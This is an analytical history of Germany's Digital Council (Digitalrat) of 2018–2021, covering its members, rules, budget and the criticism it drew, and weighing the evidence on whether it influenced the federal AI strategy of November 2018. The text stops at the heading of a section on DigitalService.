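# Germany's Digital Council (Digitalrat) under Katrin Suder, 2018–2021

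## Who sat on the Digital Council and how it worked

The Digital Council (Digitalrat) was a panel of outside experts that advised the German federal government on digital policy from August 2018 until the parliamentary term ended in autumn 2021. The Federal Chancellery, then Angela Merkel's office, set it up and received its advice. Katrin Suder, a physicist and former McKinsey partner who had recently left a senior post in the defence ministry, chaired it. The council began with ten members, no powers and very little money. Members have since said that it contributed to Germany's AI strategy of November 2018 and to several reforms of public administration. It is hard to establish how much it contributed, partly because of the rules it worked under.

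### From the coalition agreement to the first meeting

Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) promised the council in their coalition agreement of 12 March 2018. Schahinian (2018), in *Digital Council to take Germany forward digitally*, places the promise at line 2025 of the agreement. According to the law-journal comment *Der Digitalrat* (2018), the parties wanted a close exchange between politicians and experts from Germany and abroad. The news site netzpolitik.org, in an item filed under *Innovation Council*, wrote that the CDU and CSU had pushed for the council.

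Merkel announced the Digital Council to parliament on 21 March 2018. In May she told parliament that it should advise the government on subjects the government did not yet know so well. In a video podcast on 18 August, she spoke of bringing experts' knowledge into politics and asked for people who would put uncomfortable questions to the government.

Much of what is public about the council's rules comes from parliamentary inquiries (Kleine Anfragen), in which a party group in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, sends the government questions that it must answer in writing. In its answer to an inquiry from the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), the federal government cited a decree of 7 August 2018 as the council's legal basis (Bundesregierung, 2019). The members first met on 22 August. That same day, the SPD's parliamentary group announced in *SPD begrüßt die Einsetzung des Digitalrates* (2018)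 that the cabinet was deciding to set up the council. The council seems to have two founding dates because the decree came two weeks before the cabinet's decision.

### The chair

Suder, born in 1971, studied physics at Aachen and at the research centre in Jülich. In 2000 she completed a doctorate at the institute for neuroinformatics of the Ruhr University Bochum. Neuroinformatics combines brain research and computing and includes work on artificial neural networks, so Suder had a scientific background close to AI. *Dr. Katrin Suder*, the CV that DHL Group publishes for her as a member of its supervisory board, lists her at the consultancy McKinsey from 2000 to 2014. She became a partner in 2005, took over the Berlin office in 2007 and led the public-sector practice from 2010.

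In 2014 she moved to the defence ministry as a state secretary, the highest rank of official in a German ministry. She was responsible for planning, procurement, and cyber and IT. She left in spring 2018 and became chair of the Digital Council that August.

That short gap led the right-wing Alternative for Germany (AfD) to ask, in a 2018 inquiry entirely about the council, why someone who had been a state secretary until a few months earlier should lead a panel meant to bring advice from outside. The Bundesregierung (2018) replied that the council could only drive innovation if its proposals were practicable, and that this took experience of how government works, which Suder was there to supply.

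The chair was not a full-time job. From 2019 Suder was also a partner at Macro Advisory Partners, another consultancy.

### The ten members

*E-governance expert Peter Parycek appointed to the Digital Council* (2018) lists all ten members. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a Berlin research institute, issued the press release on the day of the council's first meeting.

| Member | Post in August 2018 | Field |
|---|---|---|
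| Katrin Suder (chair) | Former state secretary, defence ministry | Public-sector management, procurement, IT |
| Hans-Christian (Chris) Boos | Founder and chief executive, arago | Artificial intelligence, start-up investment |
| Urs Gasser | Executive director, Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University | Internet and society, law |
| Stephanie Kaiser | Founder and manager, Heartbeat Labs | Digital health, consumer software |
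| Ijad Madisch | Co-founder and chief executive, ResearchGate | Online network for scientists; trained in virology |
| Viktor Mayer-Schönberger | Professor, Oxford Internet Institute | Internet governance and regulation |
| Beth Simone Noveck | Professor, New York University; chief innovation officer, State of New Jersey | Technology in government |
| Peter Parycek | Head of the Competence Center Public IT, Fraunhofer FOKUS | Digital public administration |
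| Ada Pellert | Rector, FernUniversität in Hagen | Higher education and distance learning |
| Andreas Weigend | Scientist, author and consultant | Data; doctorate in physics |

Four of the council's ten members were women. Six members came from universities and research, three had founded companies, and Suder had worked in consulting and then in government. Five had posts abroad. Gasser worked at Harvard, Mayer-Schönberger at Oxford and Noveck in New York, while Weigend taught in California and Parycek held a second post at Krems in Austria.

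Noveck had done similar work at a higher level than any other member, as the first deputy chief technology officer of the United States under Barack Obama and as an adviser to the British prime minister David Cameron.

The government told the AfD that it had looked for this mixture on purpose: scientists and "doers", new founders and established entrepreneurs, people who had advised governments and people who had not. It had picked them as individuals, it said, and none of them sat there for an association. (The absence of anyone from the organised digital-rights groups was one of the first objections to the council.)

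Noveck described her recruitment in *How Germany plans to push digitization* (2019), an interview with the German international broadcaster DW. Merkel's chief of staff phoned her to discuss themes the council might take up, and then Merkel phoned to invite her. Noveck had sat on many councils that wrote a report and changed little. She was persuaded by a promise that, as she understood it, the government would turn this council's advice directly into action where appropriate.

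The council seems to have had nine members by the end. DW still counted ten in May 2019, but in *Digitaler Staat*, a May 2021 episode of the German government's podcast, Kaiser, who appeared alongside Madisch, repeatedly spoke of a group of nine. Somebody had presumably left in between, but it is unclear who or when.

### What the decree laid down

Under the decree, the council's only task was to advise the federal government on shaping digital change in society, working life, the economy and public administration. Its members were to have particular knowledge and experience of digitalisation. They served only for the current parliamentary term, so the council would end with the government that appointed it unless a new government renewed it.

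Two further clauses matter more for anyone trying to trace what the council did. Its meetings were confidential. It could publish its decisions and opinions, but only in agreement with the Chancellery, and publication would then take place on the government's own website. (The case for and against such secrecy is a subject in itself.)

These terms look tighter than those of two older advisory bodies that also worked with the Chancellery. The Regulatory Control Council (Normenkontrollrat), which checks what new rules will cost those who must follow them, has had its own statute since 2006, and its members serve for five years. By law, its opinion on a bill goes to parliament with the bill, so any member of the Bundestag can compare the advice with the outcome. The Council for Sustainable Development publishes most of its work on its own responsibility, and the Chancellery decides on publication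 only for opinions that a committee of state secretaries has requested. The Digital Council had neither arrangement, so an outsider who wants to know what it recommended has to rely on what the Chancellery agreed to release, the government's answers to parliament and what members said in interviews.

Within these limits, the members could give opinions at the government's request or on their own initiative, and they decided how to work.

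The Chancellery assessed the council's opinions and might then take them to the ministries concerned or to the cabinet. The government told the FDP that it could not state general criteria for this. It said the council would be judged by the effect of its opinions on political measures, a demanding test for a body that met in private, but gave no date or method for applying it.

### The money

Merkel had called the council "schlagkräftig", roughly "powerful", and the AfD asked what budget and powers justified the word. The government answered in September 2018 that the council had no budget of its own and no powers, and needed neither, because its value lay in its members' experience. Four months later the government told the FDP that the Chancellery's 2019 budget contained €90,000 for the council's work. This is compatible with the earlier answer because the Chancellery held the money.

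This was a small sum, about €9,000 per member for the year. For the same year, the Chancellery set aside €440,000 for the Regulatory Control Council and almost €8 million for the Council for Sustainable Development, which runs funding programmes and public dialogues as well as giving advice. The Digital Council had no money for publicity. Its members served in an honorary capacity, and in September 2018 the government had not yet decided how much to pay them in expenses.

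A budget of this size would hardly have paid for a permanent staff or commissioned research. The council relied instead on the time of its ten busy members, their networks (which the government said it was also counting on) and their access to the chancellor.

### Topics, preparation and the meetings with Merkel

Before the first meeting two different lists of topics were in circulation. Merkel's podcast mentioned broadband, the programme to equip schools with digital technology, an online portal for public services, and artificial intelligence. Suder's list, which the AfD took from the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, had five items:

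- changes in society
- the future of work
- the handling of data
- the founding of companies
- new forms of public participation

Fraunhofer FOKUS listed nearly the same five topics on the day of the launch, but treated the effect of digitalisation on culture and society as a theme running through the other four. The AfD asked which list would take priority and was told only that the council would decide how it worked. Artificial intelligence was on Merkel's list but not on Suder's.

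The council settled on five focus topics because, as Kaiser explained on the podcast, digitalisation is so broad that without a focus the members would have achieved nothing in many areas. Her examples included entrepreneurship, which matches the 2018 list, and the "digital state", which does not appear there under that name. The topics may have shifted somewhat over three years, or members may have used different labels for them.

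Kaiser also described how the council handled a topic. One or two members prepared it, since members had more to say on some subjects than on others. They then brought it to the full group for a lively discussion, in which the others often rejected the first idea and then the second. The group presented its agreed proposals to Merkel and several ministers. Kaiser said the members always reached a common position eventually and all supported it. The government therefore received a single recommendation and did not hear what the members had disagreed about.

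After the council had discussed a topic, one or two members sometimes stayed involved while officials worked on the proposal. Parycek did this with register modernisation, the plan to link the records of different public offices through a common identifier for each person. Kaiser and Madisch did the same for DigitalService, a software company that the federal government owns. Kaiser found this work wearing at times because there was always another hurdle and another person to convince. The work went well beyond giving advice, and one would expect the members' influence to be easiest to see there.

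The members were to meet the chancellor at least twice a year, according to Schahinian. Noveck said in the DW interview that Merkel was highly engaged and "grills you". Madisch, who had joined as a sceptic, said the government listened well and worked well with the group, though more slowly than a company would. He said Gasser had taught him that some of that slowness has a purpose when 80 million people depend on the result. All three were still members when they spoke, and Kaiser and Madisch were guests on the government's own programme, so their satisfaction with the procedure deserves a little more caution than their description of it, which is probably reliable.

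### The council among the other digital bodies

The Digital Council was one of many new bodies, and contemporaries had trouble telling them apart. In November 2018 the Bundestag's research service listed the units, commissions and advisory boards for digitalisation and AI that the government had created in the previous five years (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Organisationseinheiten zu Digitalisierung*, 2018). The list runs to nearly four pages and covers the Chancellery and thirteen ministries. The same month a group of Green members of parliament complained that one could hardly see where one body's responsibilities ended and the next one's began (Rößner, Christmann and colleagues, *Digitalgremien der Bundesregierung*, 2018).

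The Data Ethics Commission is the body most easily confused with the Digital Council, because it also consisted of unpaid outside experts and started work within weeks of it, in September 2018. However, the commission belonged to the interior and justice ministries and had to produce ethical guidelines for data, algorithms and AI, with concrete proposals for rules. The government gave the Digital Council a less definite task, which was to supply ideas, outside advice and, in the government's phrase, a tailwind for modernisation. The commission was also better funded. In a further answer to the FDP in November 2018, the Bundesregierung (2018) put the commission's planned costs at about €360,000 for 2018 and 2019 together.

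The Digital Cabinet, unlike the Digital Council, was a cabinet committee made up of members of the government, and its job was to coordinate digital policy across the ministries. Germany had no digital ministry, and the government did not want one because, it argued, digital policy could not sensibly be separated from the subjects of the individual ministries. In the questions printed with the Bundesregierung's *Digitalpolitischer Bundeshaushalt 2021* (2021), the Greens described the Digital Cabinet as an attempt to bring at least 15 "digital ministers" to one table, and counted only four meetings since 2018. They added that each ministry remained solely responsible for its own projects. A Digital Council proposal that had persuaded Merkel therefore still needed a ministry willing to carry it out.

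## The arguments for and against a confidential expert council

Commentators on the Digital Council in 2018 argued over which experts should advise the government on digital policy, whether they should do so in private, and whether another panel would speed up projects that were already late. Few disputed that the government needed expert advice. The opposition parties raised many of these objections in parliamentary inquiries. Some of the government's written replies are good, but others barely address the question.

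### What the government hoped to gain

The government expected the best and most honest advice from a mix of people who did not represent associations. This was reasonable, since a delegate from an association answers to its members and cannot easily give up a position halfway through a discussion. People who speak only for themselves can, and Kaiser's description of members throwing out one idea after another suggests that they did.

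The government probably also needed outside advisers because the Chancellery had recruited few people from outside government to work on digital policy. The Chancellery created 31 digital policy posts during 2018. The government told the FDP that 17 of them had been filled by early November, 13 with people who already worked for the federal government.

Merkel wanted the council to ask uncomfortable questions and, in the words of Fraunhofer FOKUS, to "advise and drive the federal government independently". The AfD asked sarcastically whether she found the questions from parliament, the press and researchers too comfortable. The government denied this and said that only this group, with its mixed backgrounds, could supply the ideas it wanted. In the government's *Podcast „Digitalrat“* (2019), Merkel said the members were asking uncomfortable questions, but the subjects she listed, such as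 new working methods and recruiting staff, do not sound especially uncomfortable. Noveck's account of the meetings to Schimansky of DW suggests that the government did much of the hard questioning.

Dorothee Bär, the minister of state for digitalisation, had a more political argument. According to the AfD's inquiry, she told the newspaper *Frankfurter Rundschau* that the council's backing would help the chancellor overcome "resistance" inside the government. When the AfD asked what resistance she meant, the government named none and replied that outside expertise could lead to criticism of existing projects or support for them, and that either could help. Bär's may still be the best argument for the council, because a chancellor who wanted to push a reluctant minister would have found it useful to have ten respected outsiders on her side.

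### A welcome with conditions

On the day of the first meeting, the Social Democrats' parliamentary group welcomed the appointment of high-ranking experts and said they should help all the ministries draw up a comprehensive digital strategy, which would mean overcoming the ministries' "egoisms". It also warned that the council must not obscure who was responsible for coordinating digital policy, namely Merkel, her chief of staff Helge Braun, and Bär.

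Bitkom (2018), the association of Germany's digital industry, was more positive about the council. Its president, Achim Berg, thought the council could complement the established associations and research bodies, and praised Suder for knowing business and politics equally well. But he said that Germany's main problem in digital policy was implementation, and that broadband, technology for schools, a single portal for public services and an AI strategy had to be put into practice quickly. If Berg was right, a panel that mainly produced ideas could be of only limited help.

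The internet industry association eco took the same position but was less patient. In *German Government's Digital Council Must Now Quickly Provide Answers* (2018), its chair, Oliver Süme, welcomed the council in principle but said that "the time for talking is over." The delay in setting up the council probably added to this impatience. When *Innovation Council* appeared on netzpolitik.org, a quarter of the parliamentary term had passed and nobody outside the government knew who the members would be.

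### The missing civil society groups

The AfD asked why the government had appointed people from research and business but nobody from groups such as the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association, or Digitale Gesellschaft, which campaigns on digital policy. The government replied that it had not left civil society out, because it had chosen individuals rather than associations. It also expected the members to bring in "weighty voices" from civil society through their international networks.

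The first half of this reply is unconvincing because arago and ResearchGate had no seats as companies either, yet their chief executives sat on the council. The government could have appointed a hacker or a privacy campaigner in the same way. The second half is close to a concession, because it left the members to decide which campaigners to listen to, if any. Even the SPD group, which supported the council, regretted that civil society was not represented and said it expected the members to consult civil society groups.

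The council had expertise in public participation through Noveck, who had directed the White House's open government initiative and now ran the Governance Lab in New York. The critics, however, were concerned with the role of civil society. Anna Wohlfarth of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, set out their case in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Digitale Zivilgesellschaft fördern*, a 2019 discussion paper backed by several foundations. She argued that civil society has the task of taking a critical stance towards decision-makers in government and business, and that digital policy had gone on for years largely without it.

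Her explanation was partly historical. Digital companies had formed Bitkom in 1999, whereas the association of German foundations first took up the risks of digitalisation at its annual conference in 2018. At a Bundestag committee's public hearing on fast networks in 2016, two associations of telecoms companies gave evidence but no civil society group did. Wohlfarth called the Digital Council the most prominent example of the gap. She wanted the government to commit to including the non-profit sector in any new digital body and to add non-profit members quickly to existing ones. She admitted that non-profit groups often lack the money and experience to prepare for hearings, and that they are sometimes left out on the grounds that suitable experts are hard to find.

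She referred readers to an August 2018 netzpolitik.org article by Ingo Dachwitz for criticism of the council itself. Its headline presented the ten members as the people meant to rescue Merkel's "botched" internet policy.

Organised civil society had no seat on the council. Whether anyone is owed a seat on a panel without powers is a question of values. People who see such a panel as the chancellor's personal advisers will tend to say no, while those who see it as an early stage of lawmaking will tend to say yes. Because the meetings were confidential, outsiders can't tell much about whether a member from the Chaos Computer Club would have changed the advice.

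The AfD asked how appointing Suder, after several other women had been given digital posts, fitted with gender fairness. The government gave a similar answer about individual merit. The Greens worried instead that there were too few women, and Rößner and colleagues pointed out that women had made up less than 15 per cent of the government's expert forums on AI. Women made up 40 per cent of the council.

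### Suder's appointment and the members' business interests

The government had a better answer on the choice of chair, arguing that proposals must be workable and that this takes experience of government. Professors and founders can easily recommend things that no ministry has the staff or legal power to do, and a former state secretary is well placed to notice. But an ordinary member could have supplied the same experience, so the argument explains Suder's place on the council better than her role as chair. A chair who has just left the top of a ministry may also find it harder to see what looks odd from outside.

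The government's reply on conflicts of interest is much weaker. The AfD asked how the government would prevent conflicts between the members' independent advice and their work as investors, consultants or founders, and what rules or codes of conduct applied to them. The government answered in one sentence that the members received no exclusive information or other advantages that could cause such conflicts, without naming any rule or code.

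That sentence covers only what members might take away from the meetings, but a conflict can also arise from interests they already have. An adviser whose company sells AI software may sincerely believe that the state should make more data available for AI, and would profit if it did. Suder's list of topics included founding companies and handling data, and three members had founded companies. Suder advised the investment firm EQT from 2018, according to The Org's *Katrin Suder*. Such outside work is normal for unpaid advisers and is no sign of misconduct, but it is the usual reason for having a code. The claim about exclusive information is also hard to reconcile with confidential meetings in which members discussed policy with the chancellor and her ministers.

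The government could have defended itself better by pointing out that the council awarded no contracts and made no decisions. A member's private interests could influence policy only through ministers and officials, who were free to ignore the advice. This defence would still not have answered the AfD's factual question about which rules applied. People can reasonably disagree about how strict such rules should be for honorary advisers.

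### Advice in private

The arguments for the council's confidentiality also apply to other kinds of advice. Officials are more willing to show outsiders an unfinished plan if the press will not report it. Advisers can tell a chancellor privately that a minister's favourite project is failing, and they can change their minds without embarrassment.

The Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt, 2019) gave a related reason when it withheld some council papers from a freedom of information applicant, saying it wanted to protect ongoing deliberations. The law allows this for as long as disclosure could harm those deliberations. The argument therefore justifies delaying disclosure, but it gives much less support to keeping a recommendation secret after the government has acted on it or dropped it.

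The AfD objected that the council would put its questions "outside parliamentary control" and that the government might attend to them and ignore parliament's. The government said that it answered parliamentary inquiries according to the rules and would involve the Bundestag's committee on digital affairs "in an appropriate manner" and in the usual way. That promise was too vague for anyone to check whether the government kept it.

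The FDP took a more practical approach and asked whether the Chancellery would introduce a "legislative footprint", a record of what its expert panels had contributed to each of its draft laws. The federal government replied that the Chancellery hardly ever drafts laws. The answer was fair, but the FDP's question was too narrow. The council's advice would normally have made it into law through a ministry's draft, which a footprint for the Chancellery's drafts would have missed. The government also wrote in its reply that its panels reported on their activities to the Chancellery and to the public, though what the Digital Council could report publicly depended on what the Chancellery agreed to release.

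Secrecy also has a disadvantage for the advisers. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law at Würzburg who had himself sat on government expert panels, argued in *Der Digitalrat* that such a body needs good media contacts and effective public relations if people are to accept its recommendations. The council had no publicity budget. How much accountability to give up for candour is a question of values, and the Chancellery and the opposition could be expected to disagree about it.

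### Too many bodies and no ministry

Hilgendorf also wondered why the government needed the council at all, given existing bodies such as the Data Ethics Commission, an ethics commission on automated driving and the European Union's expert group on AI. He still supported it, arguing that the first industrial revolution had driven millions into misery and that governments should think about the effects of the current one early. The FDP was harsher and called the government's digital bodies an "impenetrable tangle".

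The Greens went into the most detail, submitting an inquiry with 43 questions in November 2018. They asked how the bodies differed, who coordinated them, and what would keep them from duplicating or contradicting one another.

The AfD had already asked the government much the same questions that September. In reply, the government explained a real difference between the tasks of the Digital Council and the Data Ethics Commission. But the AfD had also asked about overlapping tasks, duplicated work, coordination and what would happen if two panels gave incompatible advice. The government answered all four questions by referring to the same passage, which contains nothing about coordination. The SPD group's press release, which named three people, had been clearer.

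The panels seem to have divided some of the work between themselves, at least on data. Merkel said in March 2019 that the council and the commission had been in contact on the subject, and that the council would concentrate on the large amounts of data that AI needs.

The AfD proposed a single digital ministry instead and asked what advantage so many separate bodies had over one. The government argued that digital policy cannot be separated from the ministries' other subjects. This argument has some force, but less than it seems to, since environmental policy also cuts across most subjects and Germany has had an environment ministry for decades. Nor does it justify having a dozen panels. The choice is partly about values, namely how much power to concentrate in one place, and partly a practical question that Germany has been testing only since 2025, when it created a digital ministry. The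 Greens examined that ministry's first year in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026).

### Advice in place of action

The FDP welcomed outside expertise in principle and said that the government and parliament depended on it. Its main concern was that appointing a panel, however prominent its members, could become a substitute for political action. Hilgendorf went further, writing that governments often use expert panels as a fig leaf to legitimise decisions they made long before behind closed doors. He thought the council could succeed only if politicians were willing to listen and if it involved the ministries' officials, who knew how to get things done.

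The government was right to promise to judge the council by its effect on policy, and in doing so it accepted the FDP's premise that advice alone is not enough. But the FDP could not apply that standard without a published list of the council's opinions.

The suspicion that the council was for show persisted throughout its existence. In May 2021, the host of the government's own podcast asked council member Madisch whether the government had listened to the members or had appointed them only because it looked good (Bundesregierung (2021)). Madisch joked that he had probably been chosen because his shorts gave the whole council a nice look.

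## Did the council shape the 2018 AI strategy?

Members of the Digital Council have since said that it contributed to the AI strategy (Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz), which Merkel's cabinet adopted in November 2018. That could mean anything from devising the plan to approving a late draft. The council cannot have devised the plan, because the government published an outline five weeks before the members first met. They may have changed it between August and November, but there is little evidence of this, and much of it comes from a letter in which the Chancellery refused to release the council's papers.

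### The order of events

The federal government outlined the strategy in a key points paper (Eckpunkte) of 18 July 2018. The English version, *Key points for a Federal Government Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists as its basis the March 2017 recommendations of an expert forum on autonomous systems, Merkel's hearing with experts on 29 May 2018, and preparatory work by the ministries. The Digital Cabinet had also discussed the strategy at its first session on 27 June.

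The Digital Council did not yet exist, so nobody could have contributed to any of this as a member. Some later members may have contributed as individual experts, but that would not count as advice from the council.

The council first met on 22 August. It held an internal meeting on 4 October and a second session, with Merkel and several ministers, on 13 November. Two days later the cabinet adopted the strategy at a retreat in Potsdam. Some accounts give the date as 16 November, but the economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 15 November that the cabinet had adopted the strategy that day (Bundesregierung, 2018).

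The council therefore had twelve weeks and three meetings to influence the text, and the last meeting probably came too late to change much. On 14 November, the day after that meeting, the industry association Bitkom (2018) was already commenting on the planned €3 billion up to 2025 and on at least 100 additional professorships. DW's *Germany tries to catch up on AI* (2018) reported the €3 billion the same day. The council is unlikely to have added these figures to the draft only a day earlier. If the members influenced them, they must have done so at one of the first two meetings or through their own contacts with the Chancellery.

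### Who wrote the strategy

The economy, research and labour ministries shared the lead on the strategy, according to the government's 5 November answer to a parliamentary inquiry from the Left Party, Die Linke (Bundesregierung, 2018). They were responsible for the content and for involving the rest of the government. The labour ministry gave its share of the organising to its in-house think tank on digital work. The consultancy Roland Berger was the only private contractor involved, and the European Union's expert group on AI took no part in the drafting.

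The Chancellery was not among the lead ministries for the AI strategy, but it did lead the broader digital implementation strategy to which the AI strategy belonged. The Bundesregierung (2018) also sent this broader strategy to the Bundesrat with a letter of 15 November. Because the council advised the Chancellery, its ideas about AI had to go through the Chancellery to reach a ministry that already had an outline and a deadline. Merkel, who had taken a personal interest in AI since at least the hearing in May, could certainly have made that happen. But experts whom the ministries consulted themselves had a more direct route.

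Those experts could comment online or take part in forums. The online consultation was open to national associations, companies and other organisations. de.digital's *Federal government adopts artificial intelligence strategy* (2018), a notice on a government website, gives the number of comments as 109. The ministries also held six expert forums on particular parts of the plan, including one on research in Berlin on 13 September. Members of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of AI experts that the research ministry had started in 2017, took part in both the consultation and the forums.

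The Left Party also asked what role the Digital Council would play in drafting, carrying out and evaluating the strategy. The government replied that the council's remit included the AI strategy and that the council would give opinions on it, on its own initiative or at the government's request. The government wrote this in the future tense, ten days before the cabinet adopted the strategy. When the Left Party then asked how the government was bringing in outside expertise apart from the online consultation, the government named the consultation and the six forums, but not the council.

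The omission is weaker evidence than it looks. The research ministry sent the answer, and its officials may not have known what the members had told Merkel in private. They had also discussed the council ten questions earlier and may have seen no need to repeat themselves. The answer's future tense could refer to advice on carrying out the strategy, which the question also covered. Still, if the council had already given useful advice on AI, the answer was an easy place to mention it.

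### Credit in the text

The English text of the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) mentions the Digital Council once, five pages before the end, in a long list of other government activities with which the ministries wanted to coordinate their AI measures. It mistakenly refers to "a Data Ethics Commission within the Digital Council", though the two bodies were separate. A translator probably merged two items.

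The corresponding list in the key points paper includes the Data Ethics Commission but not the council. The council was therefore added between July and November, but only as a body to coordinate with, not as a source of ideas.

The government did credit other advisers. In the foreword, it wrote that the expert forums and the public consultation had helped develop the July outline. In a passage on banking, it wrote that recommendations on AI from the FinTech Council, a panel on financial technology, had gone into the strategy. It also marked a page-long passage on digital skills and critical thinking as based on recommendations from the Data Ethics Commission.

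The comparison with the commission especially weakens the case for the Digital Council's influence, because the commission started work slightly later and still got its recommendations into the text. Those recommendations were public, so anyone could check what the ministries had done with them. A ministry might well have hesitated to cite a confidential opinion from the Digital Council. Confidentiality may therefore explain why the council received no credit, but it is not evidence that the council deserved any.

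### What changed between July and November

The strategy deals with "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve particular problems, rather than machines with the full range of human abilities. It covers twelve fields of action, from research and start-ups to technical standards and public debate. The government allocated €500 million in the 2019 budget for that year and the following ones, and planned to spend about €3 billion by 2025, partly from an increase in research spending that it had already planned. It hoped that business, research institutions and the federal states would at least double the total.

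Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, thought the professorships were a strong signal but found the money far too little for a technology the government itself considered so important. He also complained that the plan left too many questions about regulation open, and that nobody would gain if the state paid for basic research and then banned its use. Michael Feindt, founder of the AI company Blue Yonder, told DW that the plan was a good start but that Microsoft or Google invested much more in AI in a single year. The Greens were more dissatisfied. *Schwerpunkte und stringente Umsetzung der Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung*, a parliamentary inquiry by Janecek, Christmann and colleagues, said the strategy gave no convincing answers on how to make AI serve the common good and protect citizens' rights.

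If the council influenced the text, the November strategy should differ from the July outline. The German text of the outline (Bundesregierung, 2018) already has the same twelve fields of action under almost the same headings, and the two documents differ mainly in their details.

| Subject | Key points paper, 18 July | AI strategy, 15 November |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Ministries pay from existing budget plans | €500 million in the 2019 budget, about €3 billion up to 2025 |
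| Professorships | New chairs in AI, no number | At least 100 additional professorships |
| Research centres | More centres, linked in a national consortium | A network of at least twelve centres and application hubs |
| Cooperation with France | A joint research and innovation network | The same network as a "virtual centre", with a joint programme for basic research |
| Start-ups | More money for EXIST, a programme for founders from universities | EXIST's budget doubled for 2019 |
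| Smaller companies | Help with access to AI, possibly through existing advice centres | "AI trainers" to contact at least 1,000 companies a year |
| Monitoring | Observatories at EU and international level, national institutions to watch effects on work | A German AI observatory as well |
| Works councils | A review of their say when employers introduce AI | Amendments to the law on works councils |
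| Environment | A general mention of AI's possible uses | A target of 50 flagship applications |

Most of these changes added a number, a budget or a firmer promise to something the ministries had already planned. The government started on some measures before the text was final. By 5 November it had approved four national research centres and begun talks with France.

The strategy also added, among other things, a fund to support public debate and research on digital technology in working life, and a round table with data protection authorities. In several cases the government explained in the strategy where the change came from. Some participants in the consultation had supported more money for professorships. Others had asked for help in using AI within data protection law, which fits the round table. The forums and the consultation had shown a strong need for public bodies and companies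 to cooperate on data, and the government said it would therefore consider building a national data infrastructure with a cloud platform.

It is harder to tell whether the council influenced the funding, the most important change after July, because the government did not explain in the strategy who had argued for it. The council might have helped to persuade Merkel. Olaf Scholz, the finance minister, attended the session on 13 November. But ministries usually want larger budgets, so they may have asked for the money without the council's advice.

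Handling data and founding companies, both on Suder's list of topics for the council, are prominent in the strategy. But they were already prominent in the July outline, so the overlap is also weak evidence that the council shaped the strategy.

### The Chancellery's letter

On 30 January 2019, someone asked the Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt), under the freedom of information law, for the attendance lists of the council's October and November meetings, the dates of later meetings, and all papers on what the council had discussed and concluded. That April, the Chancellery provided the November list and the dates but refused the rest.

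It had no attendance list for 4 October because the meeting was internal. The members seem to have met on their own, and the letter contains less information about this meeting than about any other. If they prepared an opinion on the AI strategy in time to affect it, this meeting, six weeks before the cabinet's decision, would have been a natural occasion to do so.

All the council's members attended on 13 November. Merkel, Helge Braun and Dorothee Bär attended for the government, along with Finance Minister Scholz, Justice Minister Katarina Barley, Transport Minister Andreas Scheuer and the government's spokesman, Steffen Seibert. The interior and foreign ministries sent representatives.

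The ministries that had written the AI strategy sent state secretaries rather than ministers. Ulrich Nussbaum came from the economy ministry, Rolf Schmachtenberg from the labour ministry and Michael Meister from the research ministry. Meister was a parliamentary state secretary, a more political post held by a member of parliament. The ministers' absence is only weak evidence that the strategy was not the main business of the day, because state secretaries are often closer to the drafting than their ministers.

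The Chancellery said that it held three papers:

- a PowerPoint presentation with the title "Eckpunkte (...)", in which the dots stand for missing words
- a short outlook written before the session of 13 November
- a PowerPoint presentation for that session, whose title gives the main topic as e-government and the digital state

The last title is the clearest evidence of what the November session covered. Two days before the cabinet adopted the AI strategy, the council met the chancellor mainly to discuss digital administration. Members later worked on specific reforms in that area.

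However, the Chancellery also wrote that the presentations dealt with artificial intelligence, e-government and the digital state. There were only two, and the title of the November one accounts for e-government and the digital state, which suggests that "Eckpunkte (...)" was about AI. The November slides may have covered AI as well, and the words missing from the other title could refer to something else. But the government also called its July outline "Eckpunkte", so the inference seems fairly safe.

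Even if the title is right, it does not show who wrote the slides, and the letter gives no author or date for the presentation. Officials may have used the slides to brief the new council on the July outline, or the members may have written down key points of their own as advice.

The Chancellery based its refusal on section 3, number 3b, of the freedom of information law, which covers the ongoing deliberations of public authorities. It counted the council among these authorities because its members advised the government. It argued that discussion of these subjects did not end with a single session and was still going on in both the council and the government, and that the council's suggestions came at the beginning of the government's deliberations. Publishing "fragments" of discussion before they were part of a strategy, it warned, could prevent the ministries from discussing the matter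 without outside influence.

This is an odd way to describe advice that had already shaped a strategy. The cabinet had adopted the AI strategy five months earlier, so at least that part of the deliberations should have been over. But the Chancellery's lawyers were justifying a refusal under a provision that applies only while deliberations continue, so they had good reason to call everything unfinished. The letter is good evidence that AI was among the council's subjects, but it doesn't reliably show what became of the council's advice.

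The members' own accounts also deserve some weight, because the members know what they recommended. They are less likely to know whether a ministry had already decided to do the same thing or had heard the idea from one of the six forums. Most likely, the council discussed AI in the autumn of 2018 and some of its comments reached the people drafting the strategy. These documents support the claim that the council advised on AI, but not the claim that it shaped the strategy.

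### AI advice after the strategy

The council may have had more to offer once the strategy was in place. It met again on 28 March 2019, and the Chancellery expected another session that summer. Merkel had announced a focus on data for AI, which was narrower than a national strategy and perhaps better suited to a small group of part-time advisers.

The government revised the strategy in December 2020. That June, the governing parties had agreed in their pandemic economic package to raise planned spending on AI from €3 billion to €5 billion. The council had existed for more than two years by the time of the revision, so it had time to contribute. In the introduction to the update, however, the Bundesregierung (2020) described the document as the result of seven expert forums, on subjects ranging from research and health to climate protection, and did not mention the Digital Council.

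## Which recommendations were carried out, and what followed in 2021

Five months after the Digital Council was set up, the federal government told the FDP that it would judge the council by how its opinions affected policy. In May 2021, on the government's podcast *Aus Regierungskreisen*, Kaiser and Madisch named three results: the founding of DigitalService, workshops for state secretaries, and register modernisation.

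All three things happened, but it is harder to tell whether the council caused them. The government's yardstick is not very useful unless "effect" means a change the council caused. Kaiser also said that the government had naturally not done everything the members recommended. She did not list the proposals it had turned down, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the advice it followed.

### DigitalService

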